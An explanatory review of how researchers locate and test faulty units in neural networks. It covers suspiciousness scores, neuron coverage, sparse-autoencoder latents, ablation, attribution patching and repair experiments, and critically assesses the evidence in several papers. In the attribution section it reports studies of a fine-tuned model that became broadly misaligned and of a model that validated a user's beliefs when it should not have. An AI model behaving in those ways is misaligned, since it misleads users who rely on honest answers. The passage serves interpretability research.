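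Unlike this experiment, *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) tested its method on faults whose locations were known. It used 109 bugs collected from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. The tool makes small changes to a network and uses the effect on its test results to judge which layer is at fault. It ranked the buggy layer first for 53 of the 109 bugs. This result is about whole layers and programmers' mistakes, so it doesn't show how well suspiciousness scores find badly trained neurons, but it does give an idea of how hard localisation is when the answers can be checked.

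### From neurons to pathways

Hashemifar and colleagues argued that faults spread from layer to layer, so a method should look for chains of neurons. Their method, NP-SBFL, begins by finding the neurons that mattered for each decision. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output score and divides it up backwards through the layers. Each neuron passes its share down in proportion to what it received from the neurons below:

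Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) × Rₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k, and zⱼₖ is the contribution of neuron j in the layer below to k. If k has a relevance of 10 and two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to k, they receive relevances of 7.5 and 2.5.

In each layer, the method keeps the smallest group of neurons that accounts for 70% of the relevance. It computes each neuron's suspiciousness from the cases in which it belonged to this group, then joins the highest-scoring neurons from every layer into a suspicious pathway. Exciting a whole pathway is harder than exciting separate neurons, because a change that excites a neuron in a later layer can switch off one in an earlier layer. Hashemifar and colleagues therefore excited one layer at a time while keeping the earlier layers active.

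They report a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for their best version, compared with 89.90% for *DeepFault* on the same six network designs. The name is misleading, because the figure is the share of misclassified altered images on which the suspicious pathway was active. The average of their results for all the altered images, misclassified or not, is 96.9%. The pathway was therefore active no more often on misclassified images than on altered images in general, so the rate mainly shows that the procedure switched on the chosen neurons.

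A better argument for pathways is that the networks misclassified the altered images more often. With ten suspicious neurons per layer chosen by Tarantula, accuracy in the largest photograph network fell to 41%, compared with 93% under the *DeepFault* procedure. On digits, however, the new method also changed the images about twice as much, which could explain some of its success there. Like the earlier experiment, this one had no known faults to find. Hashemifar and colleagues point out that no network classifies everything correctly, so a misclassification does not necessarily imply a bug.

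### Warnings while the model runs

Suspiciousness scores need the right answers, which engineers don't have once a network is in use. They can still check whether the network's activations on a new input resemble those on its training data. Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2018, measures this resemblance. As Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, it has several versions, which use different measures of distance. One is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how neurons normally vary together:

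d = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

In this formula, a is the list of activations on the new input, μ is their average on the training data, and Σ is a table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. Suppose two neurons each have an average activation of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both activations are 1.5, the distance is 1.5. If one is 1.5 and the other is −1.5, the distance is 6.7. Each neuron is still within its usual range in the second case, but the combination is very unusual.

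Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, looked at unusual combinations more directly. For every pair of neurons n and m, they calculated how often m was active when n was:

rate(n, m) = (training inputs on which both are active) / (training inputs on which n is active)

A rare co-activation occurs when two neurons are active together and the pair has a low rate, such as under 5%. The rate depends on the order of the pair. If n is active on 1,000 training images, m on 50, and both on 40, then rate(n, m) is 40/1,000, or 4%, which is rare, and rate(m, n) is 40/50, or 80%. A neuron that seldom fires will therefore produce many rare co-activations when it does.

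The team trained four networks on small pictures of clothing and left one class, either ankle boots or shirts, out of the training data. They then counted rare co-activations on 10,000 test pictures from all ten classes. In the first network, which had never seen ankle boots, the counts with a 5% cut-off were:

| Test pictures | Number | Median count | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 8,265 | 9,380 | 739,477 |
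| Misclassified | 735 | 13,811 | 688,498 |
| Ankle boots | 1,000 | 85,318 | 494,998 |

Pictures of boots typically produced about nine times as many rare co-activations as correctly classified pictures. Ordinary mistakes produced only about 1.5 times as many, and the highest count came from a correctly classified picture. The general pattern held in all four networks. Myllyaho and colleagues therefore see most promise in monitoring the average count over many inputs, which would rise if a new kind of input began arriving. They doubt that the count alone can identify individual wrong answers. A high count is also weak evidence of a defect, because a network trained without boots can't be expected to recognise one.

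### The dispute over neuron coverage

Some researchers have used activations to judge the tests themselves. In ordinary software, a line of code that no test runs might hide a bug that no test could reveal, so programmers try to cover as many lines as possible. Line coverage is of little use for a neural network, since almost any input runs the same code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons instead:

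neuron coverage = (neurons active above a threshold on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

With a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 MNIST test images covered 57.7% of the neurons in one digit network and 83.6% in another. By this standard, even a large test set can leave many of a network's neurons untested.

Part of that shortfall may come from the threshold. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) found in *DeepGauge* that output ranges vary greatly between neurons, so one threshold can't suit them all. They divided each neuron's range on the training data into equal sections and counted how many sections the test activations fell into. If a neuron ranges from 0 to 10 in training and there are five sections, test activations of 1, 3 and 3.5 cover two of them, or 40%. A separate measure, neuron boundary coverage, counts activations outside the training range, such as 12.

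All of this assumes that higher coverage makes tests better at finding faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues challenged that assumption in 2020. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Harel-Canada's team took a standard attack, which repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase the network's error, and added a second goal of raising neuron coverage. The attack then became worse at producing images that the network misclassified.

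Yang and colleagues' own results, on four datasets and nine models, were also unfavourable to coverage-guided testing. Attacks that followed the gradient of the error found more failures than a tool that searched for higher coverage. The team also retrained networks separately on test images that had raised coverage and on images that had not, and found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting networks. However, retraining on the failures found by gradient attacks did not repair those found by the coverage tool, or vice versa. The two methods seem to expose different weaknesses, so the coverage tool may still be worth running.

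Aghababaeyan, Bagherzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, attribute the problem to the analogy with code. Software testers assume that similar inputs will pass or fail together, so one test can stand for many. This assumption fails for networks, which can classify one image correctly and misclassify another that looks the same to the human eye. Activating a neuron once also doesn't exercise a network's logic the way running a line of code exercises a program's.

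One response has been to build better measures. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which uses no threshold and measures how widely the neurons in a layer vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues object that adding tests can lower NLC. If a neuron's activations on two tests are 10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original tests. Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the total then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, changing the order reduced the total by up to 10.42%.

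Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also dispute how researchers have judged coverage. A test set of only tricky cases may reveal many faults and still leave most of the network's normal behaviour unexamined. On this view, a coverage measure is meant to show what the tests have missed, so finding few misclassified images is not a decisive failure. The point is fair, but it also limits what coverage can do for someone looking for defects, because an uncovered neuron shows that a test is missing and gives no reason to think the neuron is faulty.

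### Ranking SAE latents

The same counting works for SAE latents. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks latents by the model's error rate on the texts that activate them. Neurons A, B and C above would have error rates of 25%, 10% and 50%, which puts them in the order C, A, B. Tarantula always gives the same order, because both scores rise with the ratio of a unit's failed to passed cases. A user can also ask for one kind of mistake, such as science stories that the model labels as business.

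Both scores are unreliable for units that rarely fire. In Kerrigan and colleagues' example, a classifier of news articles, the dictionary has 6,144 latents. If the model were wrong on 10% of texts and each latent fired on three random texts, about six latents would by chance fire only on errors and top the ranking.

Five doctoral students tried the tool on the news classifier. Some found latents with high error rates where the model's apparent errors seemed reasonable given the short snippets shown. Without the full article, they could not tell whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled. A ranking by errors is only as reliable as the labels that define an error, but a latent that leads someone to a batch of wrong labels is still useful because those labels can be corrected.

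Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a language model for latents that predict faulty programs. They gave the small model Gemma 2 2B short Python problems from a benchmark of 1,000, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three of its tests. They recorded latents in all 26 layers at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. To rank the latents, they used a t-statistic, which divides the difference between a latent's average activation on the two groups by the uncertainty in that difference:

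t = (mean for wrong − mean for right) / √(σ²wrong / Nwrong + σ²right / Nright)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the activations and N is the number of programs in each group. The top latent, in layer 19, seemed to be an excellent alarm. It flagged 98.5% of the wrong programs (its recall), and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong (its precision). The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

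F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The latent's F1 of 0.821, which Tahimic and Cheng call reliable error detection, is slightly lower than flagging every program as wrong would score if the test problems had the same share of failures as the whole set. The model solved 29.9% of the problems in the whole set, so flagging every program would have a precision of about 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824.

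Out of 1,000 programs, about 701 would be wrong and 299 correct. The latent would flag roughly 982 of them, including 292 of the correct ones. Of the roughly 18 it would not flag, about 11 would be wrong.

AUROC is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on the share of wrong programs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The latent scored about 0.6, which is a real but weak link to errors.

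Tahimic and Cheng found another latent that predicts correct programs, also with an AUROC of about 0.6. Because its F1 was only 0.504, they concluded that the model represents errors but has no comparable signal for correctness. Yet this latent did better than calling every program correct, which would give an F1 of 0.460, while the error latent, which they considered reliable, did not beat calling every program wrong. Most of the gap between the error latent's F1 of 0.821 and 0.504 arises because wrong programs were more than twice as common. In a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, 38.4% of programs passed, and the error latent's F1 was 0.772, compared with 0.762 for calling every program wrong.

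It is also unclear what the error latent detects. Tahimic and Cheng describe it as an anomaly detector, partly because it makes tokens such as "None" more likely. But the latent's effect on the output need not match what activates it. They measured the latent's activation before the model wrote any code, so it can't have responded to a mistake in the program. It may instead respond to problems that are hard for the model.

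They also tried to improve the programs by steering a different latent, one that was active more often before correct programs than before wrong ones. Raising its activation fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the base model's pass rate, that is about 28 repairs and 44 new failures per 1,000 programs. When they removed the latent's direction from the model's weights, 83.6% of the correct programs failed, compared with 19.0% for a control latent. In their example, the model wrote comments or empty text instead of working code. The latent seems to be necessary for writing any code, not only correct code.

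## How is an odd unit shown to cause a wrong answer?

A unit that is active whenever a network makes mistakes may cause them or only accompany them. The latent that predicted faulty programs, for example, may have responded to hard problems without causing the errors. To find out, researchers change a unit's activation and see whether the answer changes. Ablation removes the unit's activity, and steering raises or lowers it. Attribution uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablation, which takes much less computation when there are millions of units to check.

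### Ablation and steering

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a fixed value, either zero or the unit's average over many inputs. The choice of value can reverse the result. For example, the toy cow detector's score was 1.0 × (cow shape) + 1.5 × (grass) − 1.2, and the grass unit's average activation over the 1,000 test pictures was 0.5.

| Photograph | Number | Original score | Grass unit set to 0 | Grass unit set to 0.5 |
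|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 490 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 490 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.45 |
| Cow on sand | 10 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| Empty meadow | 10 | 0.3 | −1.2 | −0.45 |
| **Correct answers** | | **980** | **500** | **1,000** |

Setting the grass unit to its average corrects all 20 mistakes and causes no new ones. Setting it to zero also corrects the empty meadows, but it makes the detector miss every cow, which might mislead an engineer into thinking the unit is essential. The detector's threshold is suited to grass contributing 0.75 on average, and zeroing the unit removes that contribution along with the information about grass. A weakness of using the average is that it can be a value the unit never takes, as it is here, because this unit is always 0 or 1.

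Steering can also test the grass unit. Raising its activation from 0 to 1 on a picture of an empty street lifts the score from −1.2 to 0.3, and the detector outputs "cow". So grass activity is enough to produce the mistake, and the ablation on empty meadows shows that the real mistakes depended on it. Either test alone can mislead. Strong steering may cause an error through a mechanism that real inputs never trigger, and an ablation may change nothing because another unit supplies the same information.

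A related technique, activation patching, replaces a unit's activation with the one it had on a different input. If the network answered that other input correctly, and the copied activation corrects the wrong answer, then the wrong answer depended at least partly on the unit's original activation.

### Four controls

A comment under *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the founders of the lab that built Monitor, describes a fix tested without controls. The commenter asked Llama how many times the letter r occurs in "berry", and Llama answered zero. Monitor showed active neurons for currencies and Indian cities, which the commenter linked to "Rs", the abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, Llama gave the right answer, two. But if Llama had been almost equally likely to give either answer, many other disturbances might have produced the same change.

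Switching off the same number of random units would test whether just disturbing the network changes the answer. The random units should come from the same layers as the suspect units and, ideally, be about as active. Many neurons are nearly silent on any given input, so removing units at random may disturb the network much less than removing active ones.

A second control suppresses neurons that are active on the same input but concern an unrelated subject, such as cooking. If this also corrects the count, the error can't be attributed to the rupee neurons in particular.

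The third check is to use fresh inputs. Suppose a model answers 55% of questions correctly, and an engineer tries switching off 100 groups of neurons, one at a time. Each switch randomly changes which answers are right but leaves the model's true accuracy at 55%. On 50 questions, the measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so switching off the best of the 100 groups will typically appear to raise accuracy by about 18 points. On 1,280 questions, the apparent gain would be about 3.5 points. It disappears if the engineer chooses the group on one set of questions and measures its effect on another.

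Finally, researchers need to check for side effects on tasks the model already did well. When Tahimic and Cheng steered a latent to improve a model's programs, they broke more programs than they fixed. They would have missed this if they had looked only at the programs that were already wrong.

### The attribution formula

Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every unit. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the latents that made a language model produce an undesirable reply. They typically use a sparse autoencoder with 2 million latents, so they estimated the effect of each ablation instead of running the model separately for each one.

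They start with the log loss L, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular reply. The less likely the reply, the higher the loss. The formula has four other quantities:

- a is the list of activations in a middle layer at one token of the prompt
- ā is the average of that list over a large range of prompts
- d is the latent's direction in the layer
- g is the gradient, which gives the change in L for a small change in each activation

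The product a · d measures how far the activations extend in the latent's direction. An ablation to the average would move this value from a · d to ā · d. The slope of the loss along that direction is g · d. If the slope stays constant over the whole distance, the change in loss is simply the slope multiplied by the distance:

change in L ≈ (g · d) × (ā · d − a · d)

Reversing the subtraction gives the attribution formula:

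attribution = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

A positive attribution means that removing the latent's unusual activity would raise the loss, so the activity made the reply more likely. For example, if the slope is −0.4 and the activation is 2.5 above average, the attribution is −(−0.4)(2.5) = +1.0. Raising the log loss by 1.0 would make the reply about 2.7 times less likely.

This latent might promote any reply to the prompt, good or bad. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore compare two of the model's own replies to the same prompt, one with the undesirable behaviour and one without. The activations on the prompt are identical for both replies, so only the gradient differs. If the gradient for the good reply is +0.1, its attribution is −(0.1)(2.5) = −0.25. Subtracting this from the bad reply's attribution gives 1.0 − (−0.25) = 1.25, so ablating the latent should make the bad reply about 3.5 times less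 likely relative to the good one.

They average this difference over the tokens of each prompt and over many pairs of replies. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every latent. This saves computation but loses some precision, because the formula uses the latent's direction and ignores the encoder that determines whether the latent is active. Two latents with nearly the same direction will get nearly the same score, even if only one was active.

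### When the estimate fails

The formula assumes that the slope is constant between the current activation and the average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that this fails, for example, on the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1. Suppose a unit's activation is 6, its average is 0, and the output is a sigmoid of the activation. Ablating the unit to its average would lower the output from 0.998 to 0.5. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the formula predicts a drop of 0.015, about 34 times too small. Integrated Gradients instead averages the slope over points between the two activations. With six evenly spaced points, it predicts a drop of 0.498, which matches the true value.

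*AtP* (2024) found that such plateaus occur in the attention layers of language models and described a second way attribution can miss an important unit. A unit can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. If they are +5.0 and −4.5, the true total is 0.5. Overestimating the second effect by 10% makes it −4.95 and the total 0.05, so the unit seems ten times less important than it is.

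The accuracy of attribution as an estimate of real patching varies widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reported that attribution accounted for only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by real patching, and made them look about twice as large as they were. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined two models that control robots and found a correlation between estimated and measured effects of 0.946 in one but 0.089 in the other. Checking the method only on the first model would not have revealed how poor the estimates were in the second.

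*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of the error in attribution patching to curved functions in the layers after the unit. Earlier corrections used the curvature at the unit itself, which had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network. Correcting an estimate with this local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

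They instead calculate how quickly the slope itself changes along the path, which takes one more backward pass, and add the resulting term to the estimate. For a single unit:

corrected estimate = slope × distance + ½ × curvature × distance²

In the worked example, the slope is −0.4 and the distance to the average is −2.5, so their product is the original estimate of 1.0. If the curvature were 0.2, the second term would add 0.625 and bring the estimate to about 1.6. Zhang and Wang use the size of the second term relative to the first, here 0.625, as a warning. When this ratio is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. They suggest screening every component with attribution, then correcting only those with a high ratio. On Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

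Even a perfect estimate would only predict an ablation's result, so researchers still have to steer or ablate the highest-scoring units to confirm that they affect the model's answer.

### The most unusual latents are often not the most influential

Dupre la Tour and Mossing then tested whether attribution finds influential latents better than a search for unusual activity does. OpenAI had previously used model diffing, which selected the latents whose activations differed most between a misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. OpenAI found a "misaligned persona" latent this way, but a latent's activations can differ greatly between two models without causing the behaviour of interest.

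Their first case study used a model that OpenAI had trained to give inaccurate health information, and which had also begun to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The team collected 35 pairs of replies, each with one misaligned and one acceptable reply, and selected the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between the two. For comparison, they also selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between this model and a separate, aligned one. They steered with each latent in turn, lowering it in the misaligned model and raising it in the aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the new replies.

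More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the models towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The team also plotted the typical range of effects from random latents, to show which results were larger than a general disturbance would produce.

The second case study concerned a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Attribution again did better than activation differences, using 148 pairs of replies. This is expected, because attribution uses information about the bad replies that activation differences leave out. The result is still useful evidence, because the team tested the latents by steering rather than relying on the attribution scores.

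The same latent had the highest attribution difference in both case studies. Its strongest examples were passages of heated political argument, and the tokens most closely associated with it included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with this "provocative" latent increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent in either group of 100. However, raising the latent in an aligned model shows only that it can produce such behaviour, not that it caused the original fault. A latent that makes any reply more extreme might lead a grader to mark many kinds of reply as bad.

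Two other studies of SAE latents also distinguish unusual activity from influence on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scored each latent on how well its associated tokens match the text on which it fires, and separately on how well they match its effect on the model's output. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the subject. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected latents that were active more often on prompts for a particular task than on neutral prompts, then discarded any with almost no influence on the output. Between 2.7% and 46% of the rest, depending on the model and layer, still did not respond within the range of steering strengths tested.

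The attribution formula shows why the most unusual activation may not be the cause of an error. A latent 10 above average scores zero if its slope is zero, while one only 0.5 above average scores 1.5 if its slope is −3. Ranking latents by slope alone can also mislead, because it picks out latents that could change the reply, including some that were not active. An engineer who starts with the largest activations will often find strange ones, but many of them will probably have little to do with the error.

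### Bible verses and the number 9.11

In 2024, several language models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce used Monitor to investigate this mistake in one of them, Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons for Bible verses, the September 11 attacks and gravity were active when Llama gave the wrong answer.

All three subjects are linked to the numbers. The acceleration due to gravity is about 9.8 metres per second squared, and Americans write September 11 as 9/11. Dates and verses could also explain the error, because September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

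To test this, the team set neurons to zero and measured Llama's accuracy on 1,280 comparisons.

| Neurons switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 random neurons | 54–57% |
| 500 neurons for Bible verses | 76% |
| Suspect groups combined | 79% in the write-up's table, 77% in its text |

Guessing between two numbers would give 50%, so Llama started only slightly above chance. Switching off random neurons made no clear difference, given a standard error of about 1.4 points on 1,280 comparisons. Switching off the Bible neurons gave roughly 270 more correct answers, a 21-point gain far too large to be luck. The write-up's two figures for the combined groups disagree, but by either one, the other groups seem to have added little. Llama still got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong without its Bible neurons, so they can't be the whole cause of its errors.

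Transluce's researchers were unsure how to interpret the result. The neurons may have interfered with Llama's processing of the numbers rather than leading it to treat 11 as coming after 8. They may also be polysemantic, meaning that each has several functions, in which case the improvement could come from silencing a different one. The selection of neurons may also be overfitted to these comparisons and work less well on others.

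The team also found that silencing neurons for climbing made no difference. These neurons seem just as likely to cause the error, because American climbers grade routes on a scale where 5.11 is harder than 5.9. This result counts against the idea that silencing any group with a numerical theme would help. It also shows how easy it is to find a convincing explanation for why certain neurons would matter when they don't.

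The experiment provides good evidence that these 500 neurons contributed to Llama's errors, and it is much stronger than the "berry" example because it includes many comparisons and a random control. The verse-number explanation is less certain because it depends on the neurons' descriptions as well as the ablation. Removing the neurons would probably be a poor permanent fix, since a model sometimes needs to know that verse 9:11 comes after 9:8.

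### A competing explanation in the prompt's format

Other researchers explain the mistake without reference to the Bible. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes such errors to how models split text into tokens. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", so it may compare 11 with 9. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found evidence that models represent numbers digit by digit. When Llama 3 8B compared whole numbers that differed in only one digit, it erred on 6% of pairs that differed in the units and 8% of pairs that differed in the hundreds. A model that represented numbers by their size should have made fewer errors on the hundreds pairs, because those numbers are further apart.

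In the preprint *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) argues that the prompt's format determines whether Llama 3.1 8B makes the mistake. The model was wrong when the question was labeled with "Q:" and "A:", and nearly always wrong when it was in the model's official chat format. The model was right when the question ended with "Answer:".

Sandoval compared the formats and found that in layer 10, the tokens that belong to the format, such as headers and markers, accounted for 75.6% of the attention layer's output in failing prompts and 59.4% in working ones. If these tokens caused the error by crowding out the numbers, changing their share should have changed the error. Varying it between 40% and 60% had no effect, so Sandoval judged the difference to be a symptom.

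Steering the neurons that looked most overactive did not help either. Sandoval selected eight whose activations were higher in the chat format and steered them towards their values in the working format, but the answer never changed. Sandoval takes this as evidence that the same neurons are necessary for correct comparisons. A simpler explanation is that these eight did not cause the error, since their activations barely differed between the formats. One of the largest differences was between 1.80 and 1.68.

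Sandoval could correct the model's answer only by changing the attention in layer 10. Copying that layer's attention from a working prompt into a failing one made the model answer correctly, and copying it in the other direction produced the error. Copying the output of an entire layer, including its neurons, produced gibberish. Attention in each Llama layer is split among 32 heads, which separately determine how much a token draws on earlier tokens. Sandoval also claims in the preprint that only the even-numbered heads matter, and that any eight of those 16 are enough.

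The evidence for these claims is much weaker than it appears. Sandoval reports 1,000 successful repairs out of 1,000, with a confidence interval from 99.7% to 100%, but these repetitions provide about as much evidence as one. The model ran at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) shows this in a study of counting errors, where every failure was identical across ten runs with different random seeds. The study also supports the more general idea that format matters, since Llama 3.2 3B failed to count repeated tokens separated by spaces but succeeded when they were separated by commas.

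Fresh inputs would have been more informative than repetitions, and Sandoval tried only five pairs of numbers:

| Pair | Error in the Q&A format? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | yes | works |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | yes | fails |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | no | not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | no | not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | no | not needed |

The text reports that the repair succeeded on four of the five pairs, but the table shows the error on two pairs and a successful repair on one. The three pairs without an error are also a problem for the simplest version of the token explanation, which predicts that a model will wrongly choose 8.12 over 8.7.

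The preprint is also inconsistent in other ways. An appendix presents the Q&A format as the one that works, although the main experiments use it as the one that fails. A figure shows single even-numbered heads repairing the error, but the text says that seven or fewer always fail. Sandoval claims to have tested every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times each, which would take more than 6.5 million runs. To finish in the four to five hours of total computing time that the preprint reports, the model would have had to complete at least 360 runs per second while handling one prompt at a time. That isn't plausible for a model of this size on the single graphics processor Sandoval describes.

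No independent replication of the even-head result appears to have been published. Even if the repair can be replicated, copying all of a layer's attention also copies any information about the format that it contains. The experiment would then show that the format's effect passes through layer 10, but not that the model compares the numbers there.

The two accounts of the error could both be partly right. Layer 10's attention might carry information about the format to later layers, where it could make the Bible neurons more or less influential. Testing this would require silencing those neurons in each format, on many pairs of numbers. For now, Transluce's result is better supported because it rests on 1,280 comparisons, while the other rests on five, and it includes a random control.

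### Misread objects in a video game

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that a plausible explanation of an error can be incomplete, and that an intervention can add to what visual inspection finds. The study examined a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character must avoid obstacles and reach a coin. The network outputs its next move and an estimate of its chance of success. The team used Integrated Gradients to show which objects in the picture raised or lowered that estimate.

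Researchers looked for moves whose outcomes were unusually good or bad compared with the network's estimate, and found two cases in which the network had misidentified something in the image. In one, it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimate rose from 95% to 98%. In the other, it mistook its own crouching character for a buzzsaw, and its estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Both errors lasted a single time step, too briefly to affect the character's behaviour.

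The network failed about one level in 200, and the failures the team analysed had causes other than the misread objects. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw until it was too late to avoid a collision. The network had no memory and chose each move from the current picture, so it could not take into account an obstacle it had seen a moment earlier. In another, the character stepped off a box and onto an enemy because the network had pressed "down" to delay a jump. Someone who found the misread objects first might easily have blamed them for these failures.

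Hilton and colleagues tested their account of what the network detects by editing its weights to remove the direction that seemed to represent buzzsaws. Across 10,000 levels, the share that the network failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. Failures from other causes hardly changed, so there was no sign that the edit had damaged the network's other abilities.

The edit made the network only partly blind to buzzsaws. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the inspection had missed. Repeating the edit made the network at most about 50% blind to them without harming its other abilities. Similarly, removing one unit to fix a defect may leave another cause of the same mistake.

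### Side effects of repairing a language model

Hilton and colleagues deliberately made their network worse. Improving a network by editing a few units is harder, because the same units usually contribute to correct answers too. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, measured this problem in three language models that write code. Their method, STAR, multiplies activations by gradients, much as attribution does, to look for "buggy neurons", then changes those neurons' weights to make the correct next token more likely.

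Like the suspicious neurons in *DeepFault*, these "buggy" neurons may be sound. The team also did not test the main results on new inputs. On a set of short Python tasks, STAR raised the share of tokens that CodeLlama 7B got exactly right from 77% to 95%, but the team measured this on the same examples they had used for the repair.

A separate experiment on side effects is more informative. After each repair, Gu and colleagues measured how much the model's token probabilities had changed on nine related cases with the same correct token and on 14 unrelated cases. The first number in the table is higher when the repair affects related cases more, and the second is higher when it disturbs unrelated cases less. An ideal repair would score close to 1 on both.

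| Method | CodeLlama 7B | StarCoder2 7B | OpenCoder 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINT, which edits one neuron at a time | 0.007 / 0.993 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.001 / 1.000 |
| Ordinary gradient training | 0.988 / 0.039 | 0.959 / 0.336 | 0.904 / 0.525 |
| STAR | 0.925 / 0.114 | 0.929 / 0.683 | 0.378 / 0.891 |
| STAR with far fewer neurons | 0.011 / 0.987 | 0.017 / 0.978 | 0.006 / 0.996 |

Editing very few neurons barely changed unrelated cases, but it barely changed related ones either, so it corrected one answer without repairing a general fault. Ordinary training broadly affected both. In StarCoder2, STAR best balanced changing related cases with leaving unrelated ones alone, but in CodeLlama it disturbed unrelated cases nearly as much as ordinary training did. The scores measure the size of each change and apparently ignore its direction, so a related case that got worse could raise the repair's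 score.

A repair can introduce a new mistake. In one example, StarCoder2 had to write a command that submits a job and requests several computers. Its first attempt contained four wrong tokens, including "script" where the command needed "job". After STAR repaired the failures one at a time, the model wrote "job" in the right place, but it also wrote "job" earlier in the command, where it had originally written "nodes" correctly.

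## Which training errors have internal units revealed?

Editing a few neurons is a poor remedy if the fault lies in the training. An engineer who can trace an odd unit to a bad setting or a batch of wrong labels can correct the mistake and retrain the network. In some cases, researchers first noticed such a mistake by examining the units. In others, they already knew about it and used the units to understand how it had affected the network.

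### Dead filters in an image classifier

In 2012, a network by Krizhevsky and colleagues far outperformed other methods on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Nobody clearly understood why it worked so well, so researchers had to improve it largely by trial and error. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) rebuilt the network and examined what activated its units. They picked one activation, set every other activation in its layer to zero, and ran the layers in reverse back to the pixels. The resulting picture showed which pattern in the photograph had produced the activation.

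The network's first layer slid filters of 11 × 11 pixels over the photograph, moving them 4 pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. The filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and some seemed to be dead. The second layer showed aliasing, false patterns that appear when the samples of a fine pattern are too far apart. For example, if stripes repeat every 5 pixels and a filter samples every fourth pixel, the samples at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 fall at positions 0, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 within the stripe pattern, so the stripes seem to repeat every 20 pixels. With a stride of 2, the samples are close enough together to capture the true spacing.

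Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The aliasing disappeared, fewer filters were dead, and the network made fewer mistakes. In the table, top-5 error is the share of photographs whose correct label was not among the network's five best guesses.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt original | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Smaller filters and stride | 38.4% | 16.5% |
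| The same, with larger middle layers | 37.5% | 16.0% |

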